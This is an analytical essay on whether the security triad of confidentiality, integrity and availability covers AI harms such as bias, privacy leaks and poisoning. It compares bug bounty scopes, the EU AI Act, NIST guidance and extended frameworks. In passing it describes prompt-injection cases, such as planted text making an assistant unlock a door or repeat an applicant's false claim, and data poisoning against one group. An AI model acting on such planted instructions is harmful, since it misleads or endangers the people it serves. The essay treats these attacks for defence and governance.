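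Microsoft treats several AI problems more seriously than a literal reading of CVSS would. It considers who gets hurt, rating poisoning as critical if the model makes decisions about other people and as low if the decisions affect only the attacker. It also treats inference attacks as a matter of degree, accepting a report only if the attacker can reach a sufficient level of confidence, but the published ratings don't include a figure for that level.

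Microsoft rates copying a confidential model as critical and reconstructing a customer's confidential record from it as only important, one step lower. NIST's taxonomy puts both under privacy, but Microsoft evidently considers the second less urgent.

Microsoft also treats prompt injections differently depending on their effect. It rates an injection as critical if it steals another user's data without a click. If an injection only changes the model's answer, Microsoft calls it a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately under its principles for responsible AI. A report that a Microsoft model favors male job applicants would presumably be handled the same way, without one of the four ratings.

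Google draws a similar line in the reward programme for AI flaws it launched in October 2025. Rewards can reach $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The programme accepts eight kinds of flaw, such as making an AI system act against a user's interests, stealing sensitive data or a model, and blocking other users' access. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues (a model behaving in ways its developer did not intend) are out of scope in themselves. An injection can still qualify because of what it causes, for example if planted text makes an assistant unlock someone's front door.

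Google asks people to report content problems through its products' feedback tools because it does not think a reward programme suits such problems. That view is defensible, since an engineer can reproduce an attack that steals an email and fix the flaw, whereas a tendency to favour one group shows up only across many answers, and correcting it may mean retraining the model.

The arrangement still affects what outsiders look for. Someone who can find both ways to steal data and unfair answers has a good financial reason to look for ways to steal data. Google paid over $17 million to more than 700 researchers across all its programmes in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

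### A bounty for bias

In the summer of 2021, Twitter offered to pay people for finding bias in the software that cropped large pictures by predicting which part people would look at first. Users had complained that it cut out Black faces, and Twitter's own researchers had found that it somewhat favoured white people over Black people and women over men. The company published the code and invited anyone to demonstrate further harms within about a week. Entries earned more points if the harm affected more people, a factor that FIRST leaves out of CVSS.

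Bogdan Kulynych, who had also studied which groups are most exposed to membership inference, won the first prize of $3,500. Kulynych generated artificial faces and altered them step by step to raise the model's score. The faces tended to become younger and slimmer, with lighter or warmer skin. Other winners showed that the software could crop out people with white hair and people in wheelchairs, and that it favored English text over Arabic.

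The bounty shows that a company can define, judge and reward these findings, even though CVSS would have scored them all 0.0. It is weaker evidence that such a programme can last, because Twitter ran it only once, on a single model that it had already largely stopped using, and dismissed most of the team behind it in November 2022 after Elon Musk bought the company.

### Reporting flaws that are not breaches

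In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed a more permanent arrangement for reporting flaws in AI systems. Reporting works for software flaws because the person who finds a flaw and the company that made the software usually agree on what counts as a flaw. But when someone reports that a model is biased, the company can answer that the model works as intended.

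Their proposal deals with this answer in two steps. The developer first publishes a detailed description of what the model is for and how it should behave. A finder can then show that it behaves otherwise, and if the developer disagrees, an independent panel decides. The developer's intention still sets the standard, as it does for integrity, but the developer has to write it down beforehand. For example, a lender that promised equal error rates could not later excuse unequal ones by saying it had only meant to maximise profit. It would be harder to challenge a lender that had promised nothing about fairness, although the proposal also lets the scope widen as people discover new kinds of problem.

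*To Err Is AI* (McGregor et al., 2024) describes a trial held in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas. The 495 participants tested OLMo, the Allen Institute's language model, and earned money by showing that its documentation was wrong or incomplete about the model's purpose, capabilities or hazards. The scope was much broader than security holes, but a panel from the model's own safety programme could still judge the entries.

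*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) applies the same idea to general-purpose models. It proposes a standard report form, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and legal protection for people who test in good faith. It also calls for a central body to pass reports on, because a flaw in one company's model often affects others. Without one, someone who discovers that a language model used in nine hiring tools favours certain names would have to find and notify nine companies.

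A wider scope would bring in more reports, including bad ones. The maintainer of curl, a program that transfers data on billions of devices, ended its bug bounty in January 2026 after receiving too many worthless reports, many written by AI. That bounty accepted only security flaws, so a programme that accepts any undesirable behaviour needs an easy way to check claims. For bias, that probably means requiring reporters to provide their test data and enough cases to rule out chance.

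### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers bias, but in a different article from cybersecurity. It sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its cybersecurity clause requires a system to resist "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter its use, outputs or performance, and treats data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality as security problems. But the clause still distinguishes outsiders from insiders, so a lender that deliberately builds an unfair model does not violate it.

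Article 10 covers the data used for training, validation and testing. Developers have to look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take measures to prevent them. They also have to examine their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, which would have helped in the health case, where the developers used cost to stand in for illness. The Act also allows developers, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. This helps a lender that does not record which groups its customers belong to.

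The division between the articles is not complete. Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning after they go into use to limit the risk that biased outputs will shape later inputs. For example, a lender that gets no repayment records from the people it refuses may keep refusing similar people after each retraining. This requirement is part of the rules on robustness and applies whether or not anyone attacks the system.

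Breaching either article carries a maximum fine of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. But the Act does not specify a fairness criterion, so a developer could argue that it has dealt with bias by equalising either error rates or approval rates. Other law fills some of the remaining gaps. For example, the GDPR's purpose-limitation rule covers the advertisements aimed at people who miss a payment, and the data-protection regulators' opinion on anonymous models covers some leaks of training data.

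These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

### Public bodies that chose security

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests the most advanced models, the AI Security Institute. The government announced that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Under its original name, the institute had planned to evaluate AI's effects on society too.

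The institute's work leaves out bias because the government ranked other risks higher, not because of the triad. "Security" here means protecting the country and its people from grave harm, mostly by criminals or hostile states, and it covers much that confidentiality, integrity and availability miss. For example, helping someone make a nerve agent need not breach any of the three properties, yet that risk is central to the institute's work.

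NIST's guidance for security teams stays closer to the traditional concerns of security. In December 2025 the agency published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which is meant to help organisations apply its general cybersecurity framework to AI. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI to defend against attacks, and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST deals with harmful bias in another document, the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, which lists fairness, privacy and security as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST does not present the profile as a guide to bias, and an organisation that adopts only the profile will get little help with it.

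### Should security teams stick to security?

One argument for a narrow remit is that someone who is very good at finding holes in a login system has no special qualification for choosing between equal error rates and equal predictive value as a measure of fairness. A narrow duty is also easier to check, because an auditor can tell whether a company fixed a flaw within thirty days but would struggle to tell whether it had dealt with "all harms".

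Security procedures can also be wrong for non-security problems such as unfairness. People who find a software flaw keep it secret until the maker has fixed it, because criminals could use the details. Few people could exploit the finding that a lender's model is unfair to group B, but the applicants it refused need that information to challenge the lender's decisions. Treating the finding as a vulnerability could keep it from them for months.

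Other bodies can still be responsible for harms that security specialists decline to handle. Many countries prohibit discrimination in lending and employment, and Britain has an equality regulator to enforce the law. The government could reasonably answer critics of the institute by pointing to that regulator.

The strength of that answer depends on whether whoever is responsible can do the job. The AI Security Institute has specialist staff and tests some models before their release, under agreements with the companies. An equality regulator normally hears about a model only after someone complains, and people seldom know that a model treated them differently. With general-purpose models, the company responsible may also be unable to fix the fault. An employer may be liable if its screening tool favours certain names, but only the developer can retrain the underlying language model, and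 it may not accept the report under its bug bounty.

A modest remedy would be to keep the remits separate but pass reports between them. When Microsoft or Google declines to treat a finding as a security flaw, it could tell the finder who will assess it instead, by when, and whether the result will be public. This would take little effort and not require security engineers to settle disputes about fairness.

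It would not cover harms that security work causes. Suppose the lender's engineers adopt differential privacy to fix the membership inference flaw, which scored 4.3, and the model becomes less accurate for group B. That loss of accuracy would score 0.0.

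## What have people proposed to add to the triad, and does it help?

Security specialists complained that the triad was too short well before most of them worried about AI. Some critics have added properties to it, bringing the total to as many as nine. Others have kept the triad as it is and written separate frameworks for privacy or fairness to use alongside it.

### Parker's six properties

Parker (1995), in *A New Framework for Information Security to Avoid Information Anarchy*, called the triad "dangerously oversimplified" and added possession, authenticity and utility. Parker had studied more than 3,500 cases of computer abuse, and developed the list further in a 1998 book. Specialists now call it the Parkerian hexad. To justify each property, Parker described a loss, drawn from a real case, that supposedly none of the other five covers:

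- **Possession.** Burglars steal every copy of a company's master files, including the backups, and demand a ransom. If they never read the files, they have not breached confidentiality.
- **Authenticity.** A distributor prints a book under the name of a famous publisher instead of the obscure one that produced it. The text is complete, but the book is not what it claims to be.
- **Utility.** A company encrypts its only copy of some information and accidentally erases the key. It still has the file but cannot use it.

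Parker thought that specialists had overlooked possession because governments shaped the field. Governments mostly worry about who learns their secrets, but a business that sells information loses money when people copy it. Possession describes model extraction fairly well, because a lender whose model has been copied by a rival still has the model but is no longer the only one that does.

Some people doubt that the additions are new. In a discussion that Caute_cautim started on a forum for security professionals, one reply called them duplicative, since information is hardly available to a company that has lost the key. Parker's burglary example has a similar weakness, because Parker conceded that the theft also delays availability. Parker also grouped the six properties into three pairs for ease of reference, each containing one property from the triad.

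In the master's thesis *Possession*, Otto (2025) argues that widely used security frameworks still neglect possession, and proposes continuously monitoring who holds each important asset. Otto rejects most objections, such as cost and false alarms, but accepts that tracking devices and users' behaviour can invade privacy and that the law limits it. Adding a property to the triad can therefore make privacy worse.

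All six properties also protect whoever owns the information. In a later handbook chapter, *Toward a New Framework for Information Security*, Parker describes the aim as helping "information owners to protect their information". One of the 1995 examples does involve customers: someone hides a radio transmitter in a cash machine to collect their PINs and account balances. Parker says this invaded the customers' privacy, but only because it broke the secrecy of their data. The lender that advertises expensive loans to people who miss a payment would satisfy all six properties.

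Integrity, as Parker uses the term, does not seem to cover bias. The dictionary definition he uses includes "adherence to a code of moral, artistic or other values", but he applies that part to people, such as a dishonest distributor, and not to the information they handle.

### Trust, autonomy and accountability

*CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (Aydin, 2025) adds trust and autonomy to the triad because an attacker can mislead a language model with ordinary text while every access control works as it should. Trust means justified confidence in what the system says, even when someone is trying to manipulate it. Autonomy means that its users keep their independent judgment. Suppose the lender's loan officers use an assistant to summarise applications. Trust fails if an applicant plants a false claim and the assistant repeats it as fact, and autonomy fails if the officers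 approve whatever the assistant recommends.

Aydin's evidence includes 12,180 trials on seven AI models. Instructions to verify information had no measurable benefit at best and raised the error rate by 135 per cent at worst, although Aydin expected them to stop models from adopting planted errors. In a separate study of 151 people, a three-minute lesson improved security decisions by 7.87 percentage points. Both results are about which defences work, so they give little support to the claim that trust and autonomy should be added to the triad.

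Aydin also offers a risk score, which multiplies an attack's success rate by its impact and by a factor for how much models differ. But Aydin sets the impact to 1 for all seven kinds of attack, so the score does not reflect how much harm each kind does. Aydin then rescales the results so that the lowest of the seven gets 0, although that attack typically succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time.

As defined, trust and autonomy protect the loan officers but not the applicants they refuse. Trust also covers only cases where someone tries to manipulate the system, so a model that was biased from the start would not count as a failure of trust.

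Arora and Hastings (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI Systems*, add accountability instead, so that an organisation can identify who is responsible for what an AI agent does. Their framework has seven layers of protection, from hardware to monitoring. The data layer includes differential privacy, and the accountability layer includes bias detection. This is more than most security frameworks offer, but Arora and Hastings say little about how to use either control.

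To validate the framework, they matched its layers to 12 kinds of attacker activity in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. This could reveal a missing defence against a known attack, but not whether the framework deals with bias that no attacker caused, because the catalogue contains only attacks.

Cisco, which sells security products, also includes accountability in its definition of AI security. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) places fairness under a separate heading, AI safety. However, the safety half of its taxonomy deals with harmful content that people submit or models produce, so it doesn't cover a biased credit score, which is only a number.

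### The AI Security Map

The AI Security Map, by Kato and colleagues at the Japanese company KDDI Research, is broader. It keeps the triad at the centre and adds six properties that an AI system should have: explainability, output fairness, safety, accuracy, controllability and trustworthiness. A second part lists 36 harmful effects outside the system, sorted by whether they fall on consumers, non-consumers, society or the companies that provide AI. One of these effects is losing a job or another opportunity because of biased output.

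The Map improves on a longer list of properties mainly by separating the system from the people it affects. Four of its entries concern the privacy of non-consumers, who may never have used AI themselves. One of these covers using AI to identify someone from scattered information, as in the experiments that matched pseudonymous forum users to their names. The Map lists no compromised security property for this entry, which seems right because every post was public.

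Its remedies for that entry, which include anonymisation, encryption and differential privacy, are less convincing. Encryption cannot hide a post that its author has published, differential privacy protects the people in a training set, and language models have identified people from text with the names removed.

The patients whom the health algorithm passed over also fit poorly into the Map. It lists fairness only among the effects on consumers, and defines a consumer as someone who uses AI. The patients were not consumers in this sense, because the hospital used the algorithm. The case fits neither of the Map's two general explanations of harm, which are that someone attacked the AI or misused it.

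### Does everything depend on integrity?

Kato and colleagues list integrity as the compromised property for all six of their additions, and call it the most influential property in the system. They conclude that protecting integrity prevents the other properties from being compromised. If so, an organisation could protect fairness by protecting integrity, and little would need to be added to the original triad.

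Their own table makes this doubtful. The row for output fairness lists integrity as the compromised property and "bias in training data" as the cause. The reference for that cause is a 2017 study of how poorly open image collections represent developing countries. Those collections were biased because their makers gathered too few pictures from poorer places, not because anyone had tampered with them.

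The claim can still hold despite this, because the Map's definition of integrity requires both that nobody has tampered with the models and algorithms and that the outputs are "as expected". If "expected" includes "fair", then every unfair model lacks integrity by definition, and saying that lost integrity caused the unfairness only restates that the output was unfair. If "expected" means something else, whether an unfair model lacks integrity depends on whose expectations count, as it does in the broader argument that bias is an integrity failure.

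The narrower definition in *AI Integrity* leaves out ordinary bias. Under this definition, a loss of integrity can cause unfairness, for example when an attacker poisons one group's records, but unfairness can also arise without such a loss.

The claim is partly right, because an attacker who tampers with a model can damage its fairness, accuracy, safety and everything else on the Map's list. Integrity is therefore worth protecting, but that alone is not enough. A security team that believed otherwise might never test an untampered model for bias.

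### Separate frameworks for privacy and fairness

LINDDUN is a method for finding privacy threats, which researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium develop and maintain. Engineers draw a diagram of how data move through a system, then check it against seven types of threat. The name comes from their initials:

- **Linking** means connecting pieces of data to learn more about a person or group.
- **Identifying** means learning who someone is.
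- **Non-repudiation** means being able to prove that someone said or did something.
- **Detecting** means working out that someone is involved, as in membership inference.
- **Data disclosure** means collecting, storing, using or sharing too much personal data.
- **Unawareness and unintervenability** mean that people do not know what happens to their data or cannot influence it.
- **Non-compliance** means breaking laws, standards or good practice.

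Security teams often use a similar procedure, so an organisation can examine the same diagram once for security and once for privacy. In *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI*, Liao, Bellemans and colleagues (2026) argue that the privacy examination is necessary because existing resources on AI threats deal almost entirely with security. They found 127 privacy threats in a chatbot that answers employees' questions about company policy and their own records. In one, stored recordings and logs prevent an employee from plausibly denying a sensitive request.

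They also added threats that the original LINDDUN lacked. One is that a model may invent personal information and present it as true. Bellemans, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Right Tool for the Job*, mention a law professor whom ChatGPT falsely accused of sexual harassment. Because the claim was invented, no secret leaked, and the professor could not have asked anyone to correct the record, since there need not have been one. Another addition is manipulation of people's decisions, which Liao and colleagues count as a privacy problem. Aydin describes a similar threat, loss of autonomy, but counts it as a security problem.

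*PriMod4AI* (2026) criticises LINDDUN for concentrating on the design stage and missing risks that arise when developers train and run a model. The extension by Liao and colleagues, published a month later, covers several of these risks. Responding to a threat once someone has found it is a harder problem. Bellemans and colleagues say that the extension deliberately stops at finding threats, and that LINDDUN's older guidance suggests remedies only for broad types of threat. They also cite a review that counted 59 reusable privacy designs for processes such as informing people, but only 19 for changing how a system handles the data themselves.

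LINDDUN does not cover fairness, but NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) does. This voluntary guide sets out seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: reliability, safety, security, accountability, privacy, fairness and how well people can understand a system's output. The triad falls under security, separate from privacy and fairness.

Earlier lists did not always separate security, privacy and fairness this way. Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2020) made fairness one of four main properties in *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, but placed privacy under security. Newer work tends to follow NIST's division. For example, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats the three as separate requirements and notes that even authorised processing can put privacy at risk.

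Version 1.0 of the NIST framework, from January 2023, is still current, but NIST is revising it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. That instruction does not mention fairness or bias, and NIST has not said whether the seventh characteristic will change. The agency also released a concept note in April 2026 for a version for operators of critical infrastructure, according to the main page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*.

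### Four cases

The table below applies the six proposals to membership inference, attribute inference from public text, the health algorithm's biased prediction target, and poisoning that makes a lender's model unfair to group B. Each cell shows, in order, whether the proposed framework names the harm, whether it identifies who is harmed, and whether it points to a remedy that would help.

| Framework | Membership inference | Attribute inference | Biased target | Poisoning against one group |
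|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parker's hexad | Yes, no, no | No, no, no | No, no, no | Partly, no, yes |
| CIA+TA | Yes, no, yes | No, no, no | No, no, no | Partly, no, partly |
| Seven layers for agents | Yes, no, yes | No, no, no | Yes, no, partly | Yes, no, yes |
| AI Security Map | Yes, yes, yes | Yes, yes, no | Yes, partly, yes | Yes, partly, yes |
| LINDDUN, with its AI extension | Yes, yes, partly | Yes, yes, partly | No, no, no | No, no, no |
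| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Yes, yes, partly | Yes, yes, partly | Yes, yes, partly | Yes, yes, partly |

Several of these answers are debatable. Parker's hexad gets "partly" for poisoning because it covers the false records but not the discrimination they cause. It gets "yes" for the remedy because Parker recommends confirming transactions, which would expose customers who never existed. CIA+TA recommends testing a model against its past performance, but this attack leaves overall accuracy unchanged. NIST's framework gets "partly" for every remedy because it covers measuring and managing a risk but leaves the choice of fairness criterion and repair to each organisation.

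Whether engineers using LINDDUN find attribute inference depends on whose system they analyse. If the lender runs an agent that searches for its applicants online, the lender's diagram will show forum posts flowing into a loan decision, but if a stranger runs the agent at home, probably nobody will draw a diagram of that system.

The first three frameworks add properties for an organisation to protect, and none of them helps the forum user. The other three sometimes cover what happens to people outside the organisation. They identify the harm and the victim better than the first three do, though they are less reliable on remedies.

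### Should the triad stay short?

A defender of the triad could accept all of this and still object to adding anything. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) calls the triad "still the most meaningful notion" for both the safety and the security of AI. Three properties are easy to remember and to check against each part of a system. Security specialists also usually specify what an attacker can do, so they can test a claim by trying the attack and seeing whether the defence holds. In this way they can test the claim that nobody with an ordinary account can read another customer's file, but not the claim that the system is trustworthy.

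Longer lists also tend to be less precise. Parker uses "authenticity" to mean conformity to fact, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which also extends the triad, uses it for whether people can tell that an output is synthetic. Trust is one of five properties in CIA+TA and trustworthiness is one of nine in the Map, while NIST uses "trustworthiness" for the whole set of properties, including security. Two departments that both promised "trust" might therefore have promised quite different things.

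A long list of properties can also make responsibility unclear. If the security team's list includes fairness, the people who chose what the model predicts may assume that someone else is checking for it. The security team may have no authority to change the prediction target, and no reason to question it if all the team's tests involve attackers.

But keeping the triad short also has a drawback if people then stretch its three terms to fit everything. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* keeps the triad partly by letting integrity cover incorrect or unreliable responses, so that integrity includes most of what can go wrong with a model.

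Parker's test was to look for a loss that no existing property covers. The harm from an unfair model that nobody has tampered with is clearly such a loss. But the test applies only to losses that people already accept as information security problems, so it can show that unfairness is a distinct harm without showing that security should cover it.

That is the argument for keeping the triad narrow and using parallel frameworks that treat privacy and fairness as distinct. Papernot and colleagues added privacy as a fourth security goal, but this was only a partial fix because it still covered only harm caused by an attacker. The privacy goals that NIST and European specialists wrote later apply even when there is no attacker.

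Security and privacy can also require opposite things. Parker counts repudiation, or rejecting something as untrue, among the threats to information, and Arora and Hastings want audit logs that nobody can alter. But LINDDUN lists non-repudiation as a threat, because an employee who asked the company chatbot about treatment for alcoholism might need to be able to deny it. A single list handles this conflict badly because it would contain both a property and its opposite. With two lists, the security and privacy teams can each make their case, and a manager can decide what to log and for how long.

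Parallel frameworks create a different problem when one act causes harm under both. If someone poisons the lender's records to harm group B, the security team can remove the false records but may not check whether the retrained model treats the group as it did before the attack. The fairness team can measure the gap in wrongful refusals without suspecting an attack. Each team could assume the other is handling the problem, so the lender would need to put one named person in charge of the whole case.
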